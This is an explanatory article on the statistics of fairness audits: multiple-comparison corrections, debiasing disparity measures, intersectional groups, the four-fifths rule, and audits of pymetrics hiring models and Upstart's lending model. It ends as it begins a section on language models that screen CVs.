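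Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the groups, tests and numerical settings before scoring anyone. Declaring the groups in advance also matters because a 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single comparison, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows when an auditor tests many groups. Zhang and Chu also recommend reporting how much the verdict varies between settings separately from the sampling uncertainty, and they don't conclude that the less precise format was fairer.

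## What goes wrong when many groups are compared at once?

If an auditor tests 40 fairly treated groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the average number of false alarms is two. Five racial categories crossed with eight age bands are enough to produce 40 groups. Checking four metrics for each group would mean 160 comparisons and an average of eight false alarms. Ferrara and colleagues point out that an auditor could also pick whichever metric suits their goals, and urge auditors to report every metric they test.

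### Two corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests and a 5% level, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the 40 individual chances of 0.125%. This is true even if the groups overlap, as women and Black women do.

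Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, detecting a gap between 90% and 80% recall takes about 414 positives in each group, compared with 197 without the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, introduced in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 2 × 0.05/40, and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cutoff, and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. In the example below, the other 34 p-values are all above 0.05.

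| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 | Both |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.00125 | 0.00750 | Neither |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag all six groups. The third p-value is slightly above its own cutoff, but the procedure flags that group because the fourth p-value meets its cutoff.

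If no group has a real gap, every flag is a false alarm, so Benjamini–Hochberg limits the chance of flagging any group to 5%, as Bonferroni does. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes more lenient when many groups have real gaps. It limits the average share of false flags over many audits, so two of the four flags in a particular audit could still be false.

### Certifying some groups and flagging others

The right correction depends on how the auditor will use the results. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider it worse to wrongly certify that a model performs well for a group than to wrongly flag a group. They therefore limit the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags.

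To certify groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a limit for each group's disparity so that all the limits hold together with a stated probability, such as 95%. They repeatedly resample the audit data and record the largest difference between the resampled and observed disparities across all the groups. The value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of resamples determines the margin of error. The limits can be tighter than with a Bonferroni correction because resampling accounts for the fact that errors in overlapping groups tend to be correlated. The largest difference would usually come from a tiny group, so they rescale the differences by group size. This gives useful limits for groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, and wide ones for smaller groups.

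They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flags. They prove that it works in large samples for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the metric counts each person as either a success or a failure. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines the same procedure with a different test for each group.

Cherian and Candès applied their methods to 6,781 people in the COMPAS data, where a positive is someone who reoffends. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false-positive rate at least 5 points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. They flagged nearly every group under 25. Among Black defendants, the high false-positive rates were concentrated in the younger groups, which a comparison by race alone would not show. They also flagged three groups for precision at least 5 points below average: women, women under 25,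 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

The guarantees apply to large samples. In one simulation, limits that should have all held at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 records and 90.5% of the time with 1,600.

An auditor may also search for badly served groups instead of listing them in advance. Cherian and Candès suggest using part of the data to find candidate groups and the rest to test them. Otherwise, the auditor would be testing a suspicion on the same data that prompted it.

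*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also separates certified violations from weaker screening alerts. In the COMPAS data, one of its methods put precision for a group of 27 white women over 45 at least 12 points below the overall figure, and two other methods raised screening alerts. These results are pointwise, meaning the stated confidence applies to each group separately, so a reader who scans them for the most striking group still needs to correct for the number of groups compared.

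### The gap between the best and worst groups

Many audits report the observed gap between the best and worst groups, which is usually larger than the true gap. Suppose a lender approves 80% of good payers in each of ten groups, and an auditor checks 50 good payers from each. On average, the highest observed recall will be about 88% and the lowest about 71%, a gap of 17 points even though the lender treats every group the same.

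The gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size. It would average about 24 points with 40 groups of 50 good payers, and between 5 and 6 points with ten groups of 500.

An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem if the auditor picks the two groups after seeing the results. A 17-point gap between two groups of 50 has a p-value of about 0.03, which would be fairly strong evidence if the auditor had chosen those groups in advance. Here, a gap that large is typical even when the classifier treats everyone alike.

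Ratios have the same problem. If an employer's true selection rate were 80% in each of ten groups, and each group had 50 applicants, there would be a 42% chance that the lowest observed rate was less than four-fifths of the highest.

### Correcting measures of overall disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance varies across groups.

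| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest rate minus lowest rate |
| Max-min ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest rate |
| Maximum absolute difference | Largest distance between a group's rate and the average of the groups |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from that average |
| Variance | Sum of the squared distances, divided by the number of groups minus one |
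| Generalized entropy index | An economic measure of inequality, based on each group's rate divided by the average |

Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit uses the first two, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the last. All six tend to exaggerate the disparity, because chance spreads out the observed rates even when the true rates are equal.

The size of the error is easiest to derive for the variance. Suppose there are K groups with independent samples. Let μₖ be the true rate in group k, Yₖ the observed rate, and σₖ² the sampling variance of Yₖ, and let μ̄ and Ȳ be the averages across groups. The sum of squared distances can be written as

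Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = ΣYₖ² − KȲ²

The expected value of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The expected value of Yₖ² is therefore μₖ² + σₖ², and that of Ȳ² is μ̄² + Σσₖ²/K². Substituting these gives

expected Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² + (K − 1)/K × Σσₖ²

and dividing by K − 1 gives

**expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance**

In the example of ten groups, the true variance is zero and each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The observed variance will therefore average 0.0032, as if the groups' true recalls had a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

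Lum and colleagues confirmed the problem for all six measures by simulating 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The error grew as the number of groups rose, because each group became smaller. An auditor who divides the same 5,000 people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups will therefore tend to find the model more unequal by language, even if its true performance varies equally across both.

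Researchers can correct the observed variance between groups by estimating each group's sampling variance and subtracting the average. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers later used it to compare results across studies. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

The corrected variance gives a good single estimate, but an auditor also needs an interval around it. Lum and colleagues tried to get one by bootstrapping data on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. In some simulations every group had a true rate of 80%, and in others the rates ranged from 10% to 90%. Either every group had 50 members or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 runs.

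| Simulation | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the intervals without the second correction never contained the true value, so an auditor using them would have found a disparity every time.

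The intervals failed because bootstrapping adds a second layer of noise. The observed rates already differ from the true rates by chance, and each resample differs from the observed rates by chance again. For a group of n people with true rate μ, the variance of the resampled rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is nearly twice the original sampling variance. With 50 people and a true rate of 80%, it is about 0.0063. The first correction removes only about half of this. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the whole amount from each resample, which they call a double correction.

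They tried it on a model that predicts whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000. The test data had five racial groups and eight age groups, some of them very small. The oldest age group had only about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated that recall varied by both race and age. After the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the evidence no longer established a disparity, though it didn't rule one out.

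Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee that a system is fair. An auditor also can't tell from a variance, however well corrected, which group the model serves badly.

### The dilemma of intersectional groups

A classifier can treat people with a combination of traits badly while appearing fair on each trait alone. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of all men, women, Black people and white people. An audit that checked race and sex separately would find no gap in approval rates, even though the classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man.

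The number of groups to check grows quickly when traits are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups in a European example with three binary traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, without including age.

Most groups defined by several attributes at once have few members, even in a fairly large dataset. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only six are Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than 25 members.

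Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide harm to them. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) criticize their own earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model for combining Asian, American Indian and other patients into one category. This would hide differences in the model's performance between those groups.

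Testing each group separately gives a result for every group, but the auditor may be unable to conclude anything from those results. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before any disadvantage could be statistically significant. A Bonferroni correction for 40 groups raises that minimum to about 70.

### Weighting groups by size

Kearns and colleagues avoid both dropping groups and testing them one by one. They multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a limit, γ:

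group's share × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

For false-positive rates, the share counts only members of the group who are truly negative.

Weighting each group's gap by the group's share of people makes it possible to check a very large number of groups with a limited sample. A small group's rate is noisy, but multiplying by a small share more than offsets the extra noise. If a group makes up a share a of n people, the noise in its weighted gap is proportional to √(a/n), so it is smallest for the smallest groups.

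Kearns and colleagues argue that the choice of groups also needs some limit, because any imperfect classifier would otherwise be unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups defined by simple rules about protected attributes. Finding the worst such group can still take an impractical amount of computation, but they prove that the search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, which ordinary learning methods can often solve in practice. They used regression to search for groups based on 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

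The weighting's weakness is that it tolerates larger gaps in smaller groups. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up 30% of applicants exceeds the limit once its gap passes about 3.3 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% can't exceed it, even if the lender refuses every member and approves nearly everyone else. When Ferrara and colleagues compared the weighted measure with their own significance test on the COMPAS and census data, no single value of γ separated the significant gaps from the others.

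### A minimum standard for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for measures of intersectional fairness:

- Minimal justice: the standard should not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones.
- Consistent conceptualization: the measure should apply one idea of fairness to everyone without exceptions.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure should not discourage people from collecting data or reward knowingly wrong predictions.

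They argue that size weighting violates the first, because small groups in the data are often disadvantaged. They also think it probably violates the third. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, and 85% of the time overall. The group's weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and both rates stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (the paper has 0.014, an arithmetic error), so the developer would look worse for having studied the group more closely.

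They found the same tendency when they added more records from small groups in public datasets. But the weighted gap stayed about the same or fell when they enlarged the whole dataset and kept the groups' shares constant. An auditor could therefore avoid much of the incentive problem by taking each group's share from the population instead of the sample, but small groups would still be held to a lower standard.

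Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether the model performs well enough for every group, instead of equally well. They offer two scores, both based on the interval

rate ± 1.64 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n)

The "optimist's" score is the lowest upper limit among the groups, which is the highest standard that the data don't rule out. The "pessimist's" score is the lowest lower limit, which is the highest standard that the data support for every group. The table gives both scores when recall is 85% among 400 good payers in a larger group and 75% among good payers in a smaller one.

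| Good payers in the smaller group | Interval, larger group | Interval, smaller group | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82.1–87.9% | 54.5–95.5% | 87.9% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 82.1–87.9% | 72.8–77.2% | 77.2% | 72.8% |

With only 12 good payers, the smaller group has no effect on the optimist's score. Collecting more data lowers that score and raises the pessimist's, so the lender benefits from more data only under the pessimist's score. Himmelreich and colleagues recognize this problem, but in their tests on 18 public datasets, both scores tended to rise as they added people from the group that determined the score. They also trained the model on the added people, so its predictions may have improved. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a lender only audited the same model more thoroughly.

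Their formula is a Wald interval, which is unreliable for the very small groups it was meant to handle. In one dataset, the pessimist's score was −11% and came from a group of one person.

They mostly don't address the problem of many comparisons, and they suggest the Bonferroni correction only for groups that don't overlap, although it also works for groups that do. The pessimist's test doesn't need a correction, because it passes a model only if every group passes, and a group that falls below the standard has at most about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The optimist's test does need one, because each additional group adds another chance of failing a good model.

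A minimum standard also permits large gaps above the minimum. If the required recall is 70%, a lender whose classifier has a true recall of 95% in one group and 71% in another meets the standard. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal recall would consider that result unfair.

### Counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) keeps the goal of equality but reduces each gap to allow for chance. A gap counts as zero if its confidence interval includes zero, and otherwise as the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. An auditor can then average the reduced gaps across groups without a small group's noise inflating the result.

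With 100 applicants from each group, the interval for the imaginary lender's 19.4-point recall gap runs from 6.1 to 33.3 points, so the gap counts as 6.1 points. With 1,000 applicants from each group, it counts as 15.2 points. The lender again has a reason to avoid collecting more data, because doing so raises the score even though the true gap is the same.

The measure may be most useful during training, when some developers penalize a model for every gap it shows. If the groups are small, the model may lose accuracy while fixing gaps that exist only by chance in the training data. The paper calls this fairness overfitting. Its method gives more weight to gaps that chance is unlikely to explain. In the paper's tests with small intersectional groups, the method balanced fairness and performance better than existing methods.

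### Pooling information across groups

An auditor can improve the estimate for a small group by using information about other groups. The simplest method is shrinkage, which pulls each group's rate toward the overall rate:

**pooled rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n/(n + λ)**

Here n is the number of people used to calculate the group's rate, and λ controls how strong the pull is. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations are across groups. For recall, a reasonable λ is the sampling variance for one person divided by the true variance between groups. The auditor can estimate the true variance between groups with Cochran's correction.

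Suppose overall recall is 80% and the groups' true recall varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then λ is 0.16/0.0025 = 64. If the lender approved 8 of 16 good payers in one group, the group's own recall is 50% and its weight is 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2. The pooled recall is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. If the lender had approved 128 of 256 good payers, the group's own recall would still be 50%, but its weight would be 0.8 and the pooled recall 56%.

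For a typical group with 16 good payers, pooling reduces the usual error from about 10 points to about 4.5. But if the true recall of the group in the example were 50%, its pooled recall would average 74%, and the auditor might conclude that the lender treats the group almost normally. Pooling is therefore most misleading for the unusual small group that an intersectional audit is meant to find. Reporting the group's own rate and interval beside the pooled figure would at least show the difference.

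Herlihy and colleagues use regression to pool data more flexibly. To estimate a model's performance for older Hispanic women, they draw on results for other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. They also include terms for each combination of traits, so with enough data the estimate can approach the group's own rate. In their tests, this was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups, and it could outperform simpler shrinkage.

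In the example of Black men and white women, race and sex each have no effect on their own, so a regression without combination terms would predict a 50% approval rate for all four groups. Combination terms can correct this, but the method also shrinks those terms when data are scarce, so the predictions could still be wrong.

Pooling through a Bayesian prior has a similar risk. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that with many protected attributes, one widely used measure becomes uninformative because its value depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

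Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson borrow information in another way. They rewrite a group's false-negative rate as

overall false-negative rate × (group's share of false negatives / group's share of positives)

For the imaginary lender, the overall false negative rate is 210/1,260, or 16.7%. Group B accounts for 71.4% of false negatives and 42.9% of positives, so its rate is 16.7% × 71.4% / 42.9%, or 27.8%, as before. The rearrangement adds no information by itself, but it lets an auditor estimate the shares from more people. In the COVID-19 example, the health system had records of many other patients without risk scores or recorded outcomes. An auditor could still use those records to help estimate how group membership relates to age, medical conditions and other characteristics.

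In simulations with as few as 100 patients, the new method produced estimates for every group, while the older one sometimes had too little data to do so. The new method's estimates also had less variance. Most of the improvement came from using the main dataset better, since the outside records added little in the basic simulations. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Further simulations suggested that it can tolerate some violations of this assumption, which is hard to check in a very small group.

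## What have audits of deployed hiring and lending systems measured and found?

An outsider can sometimes find out whom a hiring or lending system selected, but rarely whether the people it rejected would have done the job well or repaid the loan. Most audits of deployed systems therefore compare selection rates. The standard measure, the adverse impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The imaginary lender approves 50% of group B and 80% of group A, so the ratio for B is 0.625.

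### The four-fifths rule and the test beside it

Under the four-fifths rule, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four American federal agencies set out the rule in 1978, in guidelines on the tests employers use to choose staff. The agencies expected employers to validate any test with an adverse impact by showing that it was related to the job. The rule helped officials decide which tests to look at first.

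Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if few people applied. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the rule no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts".

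In a lawsuit, the plaintiff first uses statistics of this kind to show that a practice disproportionately screens out one group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

The ratio takes no account of chance, so courts and auditors also use a significance test. A common one divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error:

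**z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the lender's z is about 14.

Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 10 applicants of each sex. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The same ratio is more meaningful at the other firm, which had 100 applicants of each sex, but the difference in hiring rates is still not statistically significant (z = 1.63). It would become significant with about 145 applicants of each sex.

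The ratio of hiring rates used in the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. For example, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, which requires at least 0.8. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with 0.81, although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

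### Why a selection rate can't show who was qualified

Neither the ratio nor the significance test uses true outcomes, so neither can show whether a system refused qualified people. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model making random predictions passes every test of this kind.

The imaginary lender could reach a ratio of 0.8 in two ways. It could approve 140 more people from group B, each with a 0.3 chance of repaying. Of these, 98 would default, and the lender would lose 105 units of profit. Or it could refuse 175 more people from group A, each with a 0.7 chance of repaying. More than 120 of these would have repaid, and the lender would lose about 44 units. A profit-seeking lender would therefore comply by refusing more people in group A, as it would under an equal-recall rule.

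Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the rule as a target while building a model. Whether a model passes depends on the test data, which the developer usually chooses. Adding well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to the dataset raises that group's selection rate without changing the model. If the test also requires statistical significance, a smaller dataset makes a violation harder to find.

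The developer may also choose a cutoff score at which the groups pass at similar rates, even though the ranking favors one of them. A recruiter who works down the list from the top would still see mostly candidates from the favored group.

They still see a use for selection rates, partly because biased labels can't distort them. In the earlier example of managers who underrated capable women, the gap showed up in selection rates but not in recall. Comparing selection rates can also push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities.

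Raghavan and Kim want audits before deployment to check more than selection rates. A developer can use the recorded outcomes in its training data to check calibration and accuracy by group. Selective labels make these checks harder once the system is in use, though the training data may also have biased labels, or the people in it may differ from future applicants.

### Four million applications scored by pymetrics

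Outside researchers rarely see a hiring vendor's records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask for confidential information to be removed before publication, but it could not veto the research.

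Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study's analysis counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers made the final decisions, but positions averaged 2,404 applications each, so employers were unlikely to consider applicants the model hadn't recommended.

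With all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in a published analysis that also combined all positions and employers.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that adverse impact should be measured for each job rather than across jobs combined, because American guidelines assess it job by job. Suppose one job's model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, another job's model does the reverse, and each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs. The combined rate is 50% for each group, although within each job the lower rate is 0.67 times the higher one.

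They therefore tested each position separately, using the most selected racial group as the comparison. A position counted as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many positions.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
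| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction for multiple comparisons reduced the number of positions from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. The evidence against the 40 positions removed from the Hispanic count was too weak to remain significant after the correction, but that doesn't prove that those positions treated Hispanic applicants equally. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator may investigate a single employer.

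The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this stage, an average difference of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

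Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation. After correction, it appeared in 16.7% of computer and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, appearing against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

The comparison group for each position is whichever racial group did best, which exaggerates differences, and the correction doesn't account for this. But the same procedure flagged very few positions for white applicants, so the exaggeration is unlikely to explain most of the results for Black applicants.

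These models showed adverse impact even though pymetrics says that it adjusts each one to avoid it. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, researchers examined seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them this way during training. One possible explanation is the problem Raghavan and Kim describe, that a model can pass an adverse impact test on the developer's data but fail it on actual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't have access to the development process.

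### What the pymetrics data leave open

Following federal guidance, the study tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. The percentages therefore describe between 748 and 883 of the 1,746 positions, depending on the group.

Thirty applicants are also too few to detect many serious disparities. Suppose 300 white and 30 Black applicants apply for a position, and the model recommends 174 of the white applicants (58%). If it recommends 12 of the Black applicants (40%), the ratio of the two rates is 0.69, but z is only 1.90, so the position doesn't count. The position would count only if the model recommended 11 or fewer of them.

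About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Some employers did not let pymetrics collect demographic data, so the missing data may be concentrated in particular companies. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they omit affected applicants whose race is unknown and positions where too few applicants reported their race. The number of people affected is probably too low, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, since applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

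The study's largest limitation is that its data don't show who could do the job. Without that information, nobody can calculate recall or precision, or tell whether the models rejected capable Black applicants more often than capable white ones. The study also has no independent evidence that game scores predict job performance. An employer might be able to justify a disparity by showing that the scores predict performance, but under American law the disparity alone can be enough to start an investigation.

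### Rejection by every employer

Many employers in the records used the same vendor, so it screened some applicants more than once. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, received no recommendation.

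Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent. They found no such excess in data from an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor, because the study had no measure of applicants' ability. The experimenters had made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, and even completely separate employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Part of the excess must come from the vendor, because 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant rejected by one of these models was rejected by every employer that used it.

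Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had 495 models score 939 of the applicants, and each person was recommended by at least 52 of them. When the simulation was limited to positions that an applicant might plausibly have considered, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

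### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public audit of a lending model examined Upstart, an American platform that uses machine learning to price and approve consumer loans for partner banks. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund raised concerns about Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. The two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

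Before the testing began, Upstart had changed its model to group colleges by graduates' incomes rather than by the average test scores of incoming students. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so the reports don't show what effect the original had.

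The monitor compared approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, but with a stricter limit of 0.90. Relman Colfax explained in its second report that a lender can build and test alternatives to an automated model fairly easily, so it makes sense to start looking for them at smaller disparities. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between group averages by the standard deviation across all applicants and treated a result above 0.30 as large enough to matter. Differences also had to be statistically significant.

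Upstart didn't know its applicants' race, so the monitor weighted applicants by their probability of belonging to each racial group, inferred from their surnames and addresses. This kind of weighting can make gaps look smaller than they are, so the monitor may have underestimated the disparities.

The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both the second and third reports. Women also had lower approval rates than their comparison group, as did Hispanic applicants in the third report, but these ratios were above the 0.90 limit. The differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's standard. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though it couldn't rule out proxies formed by combinations of inputs.

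The public reports leave out the exact ratios. They also state that the approval disparities don't by themselves show a legal violation, and that such disparities are not unusual in credit models. Upstart similarly called them "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

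An approval ratio can't show whether Upstart refused more good payers in one group than another. The monitor had no repayment records for refused applicants and considered such records very difficult to simulate realistically. But it found that the model overpredicted default among people who received loans, which suggests that some refused applicants would have repaid.

### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

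The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so the monitor searched for models that would reduce the disparity without performing meaningfully worse. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidate models.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Rises to at least 0.90 |
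| Loans that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The last two rows assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was untrue. They also show why the parties' interests differed. Upstart's immediate income would have risen because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, but its partners would have borne the expected losses.

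The monitor based its standard on the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. When Upstart tested that model on five portions of its data, the average error had a standard error of about 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so Upstart should also accept a fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

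Upstart compared the two models' errors on the same portions of data, which cancels much of the variation that affects both and can reveal small differences. A fairer model might be reliably less accurate by that method and still fall within the monitor's range.

Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate. The monitor's method is similar to checking whether confidence intervals overlap, which can miss a real difference. But the monitor mainly argued that a real difference may be too small to matter. In one of its tests, a fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This is limited evidence, because the test used a simplified model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of the fairer model.

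Even so, statistical uncertainty is an awkward way to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up. The monitor calculated that using 15 portions of data instead of five would shrink its range from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would then only just qualify, even though the lender's need for accuracy would be the same. Some lenders instead set a tolerance in advance, such as a 5% deterioration in performance, which at least makes the judgement explicit.

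The two candidates also made different errors in predicting default, which is the positive outcome here. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. Model 4 had higher precision and lower recall, so it wrongly labeled fewer good payers as defaulters but missed more people who would default. One sentence in the report describes the effect on recall backwards. Model 4 may have been the better choice for good payers whom Upstart would otherwise refuse.

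Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of a particular model. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 limit, but rejected this one because it said the method would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The monitor replied that lenders may rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model exactly, because developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure.

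The parties' joint statement, in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), describes the disagreement. According to the copy Upstart published, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Upstart planned to use its new technique only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs.

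### Language models that screen CVs

Employers now also use general-purpose language models to read CVs. These systems are easier to test from outside because an auditor can write the CVs and so control the applicants' qualifications.

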